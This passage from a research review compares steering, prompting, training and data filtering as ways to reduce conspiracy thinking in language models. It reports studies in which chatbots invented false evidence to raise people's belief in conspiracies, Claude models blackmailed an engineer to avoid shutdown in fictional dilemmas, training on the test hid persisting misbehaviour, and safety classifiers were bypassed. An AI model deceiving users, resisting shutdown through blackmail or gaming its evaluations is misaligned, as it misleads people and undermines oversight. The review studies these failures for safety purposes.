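| 7 billion | General mathematics | −0.37 | −0.47 |
| 7 billion | The average of all the concepts | −0.20 | −0.16 |
| 32 billion | General mathematics | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| 32 billion | The average of all the concepts | −0.29 | −0.22 |

When the vectors were built by comparison with a single set of background text, which is the more common choice, subtracting the parent concept's vector lowered the child concept *more* than the parent. This is probably because all the vectors built this way shared a large component. In these two models, the average cosine similarity between two concepts' vectors was about 0.74. Subtracting the average of all the concepts' vectors, which Gangloff calls centring, removes that component and brings the average similarity to zero.

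The shared component seems to be a style of writing. When Gangloff added uncentred vectors at high strength, 94% of the words the model wrote were connectives such as "so", "therefore" and "let". A conspiracy vector built by contrasting conspiracy text with ordinary text could easily share a style of insinuation and alarm with vectors for political anger or tabloid journalism.

Centring didn't make the edits precise. Within the useful range of strengths, the parent typically ranked only 17th to 48th among the 136 concepts by how far its reading moved. Some of this imprecision comes from the measurement, because the parent ranked only 44th to 86th even when Gangloff inserted real sentences about it into a text. General disruption also explains some of the apparent success. When a judge model compared steered with unsteered texts on how much they were about the parent, the subtraction got a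 net score of −0.18, but subtracting random directions also got −0.11.

At much higher strengths, the effect reversed. Subtracting a vector 1.3 times as long as a typical activation raised the parent's reading by at least 28 standard deviations. The readings on its relatives rose by 25 to 143 standard deviations, and those on unrelated concepts rose too. The text was incoherent and full of stray punctuation, not about the parent, so the readings were no longer a reliable measure of the concepts. A developer who judged a strong conspiracy edit by its readings alone could be badly misled.

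Gangloff also tried ablation, which sets the reading to zero instead of subtracting a fixed amount. This lowered the parent concept by 0.58 standard deviations with little loss of fluency, a cleaner result than subtraction. Shah and colleagues, however, had found that ablation barely affected harmful answers. It would be useful to know whether ablation also left the child concept intact.

These vectors steer text rather weakly, so the figures may not carry over to a persona such as the conspiracy theorist. Still, distrust of official accounts is something like a parent concept of conspiracy thinking, since nearly every conspiracy theory involves it, but people often distrust official accounts without believing in a conspiracy. Subtracting a conspiracy vector is therefore more like subtracting a child concept, which the experiment with twelve pairs didn't cover.

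### When one belief seems to move others

The closest thing to an experiment on worldviews concerns a model's beliefs about its own consciousness. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) built a vector from 2,472 exchanges in which a model either affirms or denies being conscious. They added it to three small models and asked questions unrelated to the models themselves.

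Many of the answers moved. Average belief in God rose from 4.58 to 5.01 on a six-point scale, although one of the three models didn't change at all. Belief in ghosts, astrology and other supernatural things rose from 1.20 to 2.11 out of 3. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement that there is life after death went from −0.73 to 0.53. Answers about moral values, hope and freedom came closer to those that people give in the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. The steered models also attributed more mind to animals, machines and the weather, on a scale from 0 to 10:

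| What the questions were about | Unsteered | Steered | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, televisions and other technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, trees, the ocean and the wind | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | – |

Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's view of its own mind is tied to its wider beliefs, and that steering makes those beliefs more humanlike. The survey answers on religion support the second claim. But the table suggests a less interesting explanation, because the steered models gave everything a score of about 7. Before steering, they distinguished sharply between a cow and a car, as people do, and steering almost erased that difference. The score for humans may have stayed the same only because it was already 7.

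A vector that made a model agree with whatever it was asked would produce much the same pattern, and there is direct evidence for something like this. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) built a consciousness vector from the same public data and tried it on two other models. As a check, Guan also asked the models about plainly false things unrelated to minds, such as whether they hold a passport or a driver's licence. On a scale from 0 to 9, the difference between adding and subtracting the vector in Qwen3.5-9B was 3.5 points for mental traits and 3.4 for the false ones. The other model showed the same pattern.

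Nearly every pair in the training data was about a mental trait, so the vector didn't separate claims to be conscious from other claims about oneself. The usual checks would have missed this, because general knowledge scores didn't change and the steering would have looked successful on a test limited to mental traits.

Guan used different models from Kim and colleagues, so this doesn't settle what happened in theirs. Some of their result may well be real. They found a cosine similarity of about 0.26 between the consciousness vector and a separate vector for attributing minds to other things, which is enough for one to move the other noticeably. But they also derived the second vector from replies that affirm and deny, so the overlap might partly reflect a general tendency to say yes.

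Guan's results for subtraction are the most relevant to suppressing conspiracy thinking. In an exploratory test, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about the causes of events in an invented village, such as whether a summer fever came from nearby goat pens. Subtracting the consciousness vector lowered the model's confidence in these ordinary explanations by 22 points out of 100.

Conspiracy questionnaires have the same weakness, because agreeing with a statement usually counts as conspiratorial. If a developer built a conspiracy vector from texts that assert theories and texts that deny them, the vector could partly encode assertion. Subtracting it would then lower the questionnaire score by making the model disagree with most things, including the claim that astronauts walked on the Moon. The developer can guard against this by balancing the pairs, so that half of the conspiratorial texts affirm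 something ("the landings were staged") and half deny something ("no one has walked on the Moon"), with the same balance in the contrasting texts. The test questions should include plain facts and reversed statements, where disagreeing counts as conspiratorial.

### Which behaviours move most

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, provide the broadest measurements of side effects. They used five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, trying to remove refusals, to reduce hallucination or to reduce social bias. After each edit, they measured behaviour on 18 datasets. They summarised the side effects as

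entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

taken over the datasets that the edit wasn't meant to affect. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If one of four scores changes by 10 points and the rest stay the same, the entanglement is 5.

Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, changed a great deal, and so did moral and political judgements. Entanglement in these areas was more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models. At worst, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case.

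Researchers often check an edit for damage by testing the model's knowledge or reasoning, as Shah and colleagues did, and Soo and colleagues did with their conspiracy vector. Those abilities seem to be among the least likely to change, so developers should treat a good score as weak evidence that the model's manners, morals or politics are unchanged.

Of the three targets, hallucination is probably the closest to conspiracy thinking, because both involve making unsupported claims, and it gave the worst trade-offs. Siu and colleagues measured the trade-off by taking the share of the remaining possible improvement in the target that steering achieved, then dividing it by the entanglement. In 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model, this ratio was below 1 for hallucination, and in four of those 13, hallucination got worse.

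When the researchers steered the models to stop contradicting the text in front of them, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma agreed more with left-leaning opinions and Llama agreed more with right-leaning ones. Across models, hallucination steering moved political answers by as much as 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Sticking to a text is neither left-wing nor right-wing, so the direction of these shifts would have been hard to predict. A conspiracy vector is more obviously likely to shift a model's politics, because its training text is full of governments and elections.

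The side effects also depended on the method. Two methods for reducing invented facts in Llama had opposite effects on how often the model contradicted a supplied text. Siu and colleagues suspect that side effects generally occur because models crowd many concepts into too few dimensions, but they say their experiments don't establish this. A developer therefore has to measure the side effects of a conspiracy edit for each new model and method instead of relying on someone else's results.

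Some concepts may be impossible to separate with a given set of tools. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) that tests for this in a model of clinical recordings. To make abnormal recordings look normal, for example, the researchers replaced a growing share of the autoencoder features with their average values in normal recordings, starting with the features most closely aligned with the target. At each step, they measured how well fixed probes could still detect the target concept and the concepts that should have stayed the same. They considered the target selectively steerable if the gap between the two was large and exceeded the gap produced by replacing random features.

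Some concepts passed the test. Others were present in the model but entangled, so suppressing them either wrecked general performance or suppressed a second concept too, as with age and disease. The same procedure should work for conspiracy thinking. The target would be endorsement of conspiracy theories, and the concepts to preserve would be distrust, politics and knowledge of real scandals. The procedure needs only probes, so it would be an easy first test to run before grading any answers.

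### What might move with conspiracy thinking

Researchers seem to have measured the off-target effects of a conspiracy vector only by adding it and testing the model's broad knowledge and reasoning. The side effects of subtracting one have to be inferred by analogy. The table lists the likely ones, with the closest measurement for each.

| What might change | Why it might | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
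| Willingness to affirm ordinary claims | The vector may partly encode assertion | Guan: a 22-point fall after subtracting a consciousness vector |
| Political stance | Conspiracy texts are often about governments | Siu and colleagues: shifts in both directions from hallucination steering |
| Religious and supernatural belief | All involve unseen agents | Kim and colleagues: a rise after adding a consciousness vector |
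| Scepticism and open-mindedness | Distrust is part of the conspiratorial mindset | Corso and colleagues: slightly more open-mindedness after prompts that supplied conspiracy beliefs |
| Accounts of real conspiracies | They share subjects and vocabulary with false ones | None; inference |
| Debunking | A rebuttal has to state the theory | None; inference |
| Fiction | The vector may represent a character | None; inference |

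The most likely side effect seems to be that the model becomes less willing to affirm things, because a carelessly built training set is enough to cause this. The link to religion deserves less weight because of the doubts about the consciousness vector.

The links that haven't been measured are easy to test. A steered model might say it is unproven that Nixon's aides covered up the Watergate break-in. It might say that the moon landings were real but avoid explaining why the flag seems to wave, which wouldn't help a user who has just seen the video. Or it might tone down a conspiracy theorist in a novel into someone with a few reasonable questions. An ordinary benchmark would miss all of these failures, but a few dozen questions of each type would probably catch them.

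### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to match the two sets of training texts in political slant and dramatic tone as well as in subject. This mainly takes labour, and the match needn't be perfect. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training text passed 0.5. However, matching the texts can't prevent the effects of steering from spreading to related concepts through later layers.

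Centring needs less work, because the comparison texts don't have to match one by one. A developer could build vectors for political anger, investigative journalism, thrillers and other neighbours of conspiracy thinking, and subtract their average. Centring also weakens the edit. In Gangloff's smaller model, it cut the effect on the parent almost in half, from −0.37 to −0.20.

A person can also choose by hand which features to switch off. Shi and colleagues describe a test of this by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a classifier to identify professions from text in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person examined the 67 features that the classifier relied on in one small model and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 24.4% to 76%, while switching off random features changed nothing.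 This is a strong result, but it is much easier to tell features for gender from features for profession than to tell features for endorsing a theory from features for describing it.

Siu and colleagues tested two automatic safeguards, one of which discards any steering setting that changes the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled. The filter is crude, since a model's politics can shift a lot without affecting how it begins its answer to an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe.

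The other safeguard applies the edit only when the prompt's activations resemble a stored example of the target. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. It also worked fairly well for hallucination, but it failed for bias because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary instructions that the edit switched on when it shouldn't have. For conspiracy thinking, a detector that responds to the topic would wrongly switch on for a history of Watergate and could miss a worried question about three burglaries on one street. Capping has a similar weakness because it also relies on a reading of the activations to decide when to act.

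In the image generators, Cassano and colleagues tried a gentler edit. They used the autoencoder features only to find the parts of an image that contained the unwanted concept, then replaced those parts' activations instead of multiplying the features. For one erasure method, this reduced the share of images with defects from 57% to 16.3%. It isn't obvious what to use as the replacement in a language model, where each sentence has to follow from the one before.

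The most direct way to protect a concept is to remove its direction from the steering vector. If *w* is the protected vector, the new steering vector is

u = (v − (v·w) w) / √(1 − (v·w)²)

which is at right angles to *w* and has length one. Pushing along *u* leaves the reading on *w* unchanged at that layer. The cost is that *u* is no longer aimed squarely at the target. Take v = (0.8, 0.6) and w = (1, 0), which overlap by 0.8. The new vector is (0, 1), and each unit of push along it changes the reading on *v* by only 0.6. Lowering that reading by 3 now takes a push of 5, which makes it more likely that the activation leaves its normal range. With an overlap of 0.2, the push would need to be only 2% larger. The cost grows again with every extra concept a developer decides to protect.

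None of these studies tested this remedy, and the results of Mueller and colleagues are a reason not to expect too much from it, because protecting a reading at one layer doesn't protect the model's answers. Developers would also have to decide how much distrust to protect, which can't be determined from the geometry. Bates and colleagues use an overriding suspicion of official accounts as one sign of conspiratorial reasoning, so protecting distrust completely would preserve part of what the developers set out to remove. If they don't protect it, the model may accept official claims too readily.

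## Prompting and training compared with steering

Instead of steering, a developer who wants a less conspiratorial model could instruct it to be accurate, train it further, or keep conspiratorial text out of its training data. Instructions are the obvious place to start because they take almost no effort, and researchers have tested how one affects what people believe after talking to the model, which is the outcome that matters most.

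### Telling a model to be accurate

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those whose rating was between 25 and 75 then discussed the theory with a chatbot, typically for five to ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. In three experiments they allowed it to invent evidence, and in the other they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

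The table shows the average change in belief, in points, for every model except GPT-5.2, which behaved very differently.

| Model | Could invent evidence? | Rise after arguing for | Fall after arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | Yes | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
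| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When these models were free to lie, they were about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. In one conversation, GPT-4o invented evidence that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour, and the participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99.

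The accuracy instruction made GPT-4o almost two thirds less effective at promoting theories but left its debunking about as effective as before. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but only about 64% as effectively as before. Based on these figures, the failures to promote the theory and the weaker arguments each seem to account for roughly half of the improvement.

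A steering vector would likewise need to reduce endorsement without weakening rebuttal. Nobody has shown that subtracting a conspiracy vector does this, although the experiment would be easy to repeat with a steered model. The evidence for the instruction is also limited, because Costello and colleagues tested it on only one model, didn't preregister that experiment separately, and had no participants who were trying to get around it.

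The instruction also doesn't stop a model from misleading people with true statements. In the most accurate quarter of conversations under the instruction, arguing for a theory still raised belief by about 5 points. A model can describe real cases of government secrecy, leave out the context, and let the user draw the wrong conclusion. Checking each claim separately wouldn't detect this, but a vector for conspiratorial framing might, if someone could build one that didn't also respond to honest histories of the same events.

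An instruction also depends on whoever deploys the model to include it. A company that runs its own chatbot can tell it to be accurate, but someone who builds a propaganda tool on the same model will leave that instruction out. Steering applied on the model developer's servers would still work in that case. Hostile users may also try to undo the suppression. On AxBench, prompts suppressed concepts better than steering vectors did, but on the largest model tested, suppression by a vector was much harder to undo than suppression by a prompt.

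A model can resist a harmful instruction without a second instruction to counter it, as GPT-5.2 did. When told to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Participants it was supposed to convince ended up, on average, 14 points less convinced of the theory. The researchers tested the model from outside, so they can't tell what OpenAI did to produce this behaviour.

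### Debunking depends on knowing the theories

The same experiments give a strong reason not to delete a model's knowledge of conspiracy theories. The chatbots had to respond to whatever theory a participant brought up. About 47% of the theories fitted none of the 18 common topics the researchers identified, so the chatbots needed to know about more than famous examples such as the moon landings and 9/11.

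In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Debunking also reduced belief in theories not covered in the conversation. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would probably post in support of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted a theory, they changed beliefs about as much as when they debunked one, but had much less effect on posts.

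Corrections also worked. After the chatbot in the first experiment had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. However, a real user who has just talked to a conspiratorial chatbot gets no such warning.

Users might not notice the problem either. In the first two experiments, participants rated the chatbot's arguments as somewhat stronger when it was promoting a conspiracy theory. A pooled analysis of all four experiments found the opposite on a combined rating. Both differences are small, so user ratings would be a poor test of whether a model has become conspiratorial.

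### Training a model to reason differently

Training could make good behaviour less dependent on the prompt, but what the model learns depends heavily on the examples. The most useful evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma.

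| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising *users* about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

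Examples of good behaviour barely helped on their own, even though they closely resembled the test, but adding reasons helped a great deal. The advice conversations worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the text, although the model faced no dilemma of its own in them. They also gave the best results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered too, as misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act.

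In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large enough set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

By analogy, training a model to deny that the moon landings were staged would probably teach it little beyond that. A better set of examples would show the model helping people weigh evidence. For example, a user might suspect that their landlord and the council are working together, and the model would explain what would count as evidence and what else could explain the facts. In some examples, the suspicion should turn out to be right. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a habit of inference may respond to training differently from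 a tendency to blackmail.

Training a model on the test itself can also improve its score without fixing the underlying behavior. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the evaluation, and its rate of blackmail fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training. Similarly, training a model to give sensible answers to a conspiracy questionnaire would make the questionnaire useless as a test without necessarily fixing the model's habit of conspiracy thinking.

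Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic about training in general. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the results above, where Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method generalised badly. They developed their better methods through a lot of trial and error and tested them on a limited set of situations. It seems sensible to expect narrow effects from training until broad tests show otherwise.

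Part of the difficulty is that the same examples can teach different lessons. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before the usual alignment training. Models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents used earlier. Examples in which a model rejects a conspiracy theory could likewise teach it to weigh evidence or simply to trust officials.

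Training can now be quick and inexpensive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. But the agents had public benchmarks to optimise against, and there is no comparable benchmark for conspiracy thinking. Trained annotators often disagree about where it appears.

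### Ablating a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses an idea from steering during training. The developer picks the directions for unwanted concepts and ablates them while the model trains, so that the model doesn't learn to rely on them. After training, the developer switches the ablation off.

The reason this should work is simple. Training adjusts each layer using a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each part of the activation would affect the model's error. If *g* is the gradient at the ablated activation, then the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is

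g − (v·g) v

Ablating *v* from the activation also removes the gradient's component along *v*, so training doesn't push the layers before the ablation to write more strongly along *v*. The part of the model that reads the ablated activation can't learn to use *v* either, because its input never varies in that direction.

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model on messages from a health forum, where useful advice is mixed with suspicion of doctors. Ablating a conspiracy vector during training could let the model learn the advice without strengthening the suspicion. However, the method is preventive, so any conspiratorial habit the model already had could return when the ablation is switched off. The model might also learn the suspicion along another direction, which is a serious possibility because probes often still detect a concept after ablation.

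### Leaving the material out

Filtering the original training data is the most thorough option. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce models that knew biology but not medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, using a classifier to mark each medical token. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but never learned to predict them. Its training loss was

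L = −Σ (1 − mₜ) log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other. In the second version, the researchers also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

With this second version, the largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, with a corresponding fraction of about 1/30. The models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The token-filtered models answered everyday health questions correctly about a tenth as often as unfiltered models.

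Filtering also lasts better than removal after training. Rathi and Radford found it ten times more robust to deliberate retraining than a leading unlearning method. They report that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found a similar tenfold advantage over safeguards added after training, in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

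If filtering left a model knowing as little about conspiracy theories as Rathi and Radford's filtered models knew about medicine, it couldn't debunk them. It could perhaps still learn to refuse to discuss them, since Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. But refusals wouldn't have produced the 12-point shift in belief that debunking produced in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

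Filtering can also make the unwanted behaviour harder to control. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained on more toxic text were more toxic at first, but represented toxicity more separately from other concepts, and standard detoxification methods then worked better on them. Too much toxic text could reverse the benefit. Endorsing conspiracy theories seems more like toxicity than like medicine, because it is a way of treating a subject, not a subject itself. Removing every conspiratorial passage from the training data might therefore give developers a worse steering vector.

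As a compromise, a developer could adapt the first version of token filtering, letting the model read conspiratorial passages but training it to predict only the rebuttals that follow. The model would learn what the theories claim without being trained to write as a believer. The developer would need a classifier that distinguishes endorsing a theory from describing it. Rathi and Radford's results don't show that this method would work, because they were trying to remove knowledge.

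Another compromise is to store conspiratorial material separately within the model. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies a way to confine certain knowledge to modules that a developer can switch on or off. If conspiratorial habits can be confined as well as knowledge can, a novelist's writing tool could use a module that a general chatbot leaves out.

### How the options compare

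| | Instruction | Steering | Further training | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few sentences | Under a minute to find a vector, much longer to test it | From about 30 minutes on one processor, plus the work of writing examples | Training a new model |
| Reversibility | Delete the instruction | Switch it off | Go back to the old weights | Train on the missing material |
| Access needed | The prompt | The activations while the model runs | The weights, or a service that trains them | The original training data |
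| Durability | Lost if someone else writes the prompt | Lost if someone else runs the model | Further training may undo it | The best of the four in tests on knowledge |
| Off-target effects | None found on GPT-4o's debunking | Possible changes in politics and willingness to affirm things | Depends on the examples; needs broad tests | Likely loss of the ability to debunk |

The choice of method often depends on access to the model. A business that rents a model through another company's interface usually can't read or change its activations, so it has to rely on instructions and perhaps a training service. A developer who releases a model's weights can't rely on instructions or steering, because anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. An ablation built into the weights would be harder to bypass, but the relearning results give little reason to think it would stop a determined user.

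Steering makes most sense for a developer who runs the model, can't control the prompts and needs a change quickly. It is also the easiest method to adjust for each input. Even then, the right baseline is an instruction to be accurate. A conspiracy vector is worth using only if adding it to that instruction improves the results, and no published experiment has tested whether it does.

### Steering in deployed models

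There is little public documentation of companies using steering to suppress concepts in their products. The clearest uses are in research and testing. For example, Anthropic used activation steering when it studied whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, presents this work as an influential case study.

Companies have said more about reading activations than about changing them. Rathi and Radford cite several developers' work on classifiers that use a model's inputs, outputs or activations to block dangerous requests, and note that people have found ways to bypass them with few resources. Lindsey describes monitors that Anthropic runs in production, built on tools that translate a model's activations into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

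A monitor has an advantage over steering because a false alarm needn't change the answer. If the monitor wrongly flags a history of Watergate, a second model can check the text and let it through, whereas a steering vector would already have altered what the model wrote. Companies could steer a product without announcing it, so some may be doing so despite the lack of public examples.
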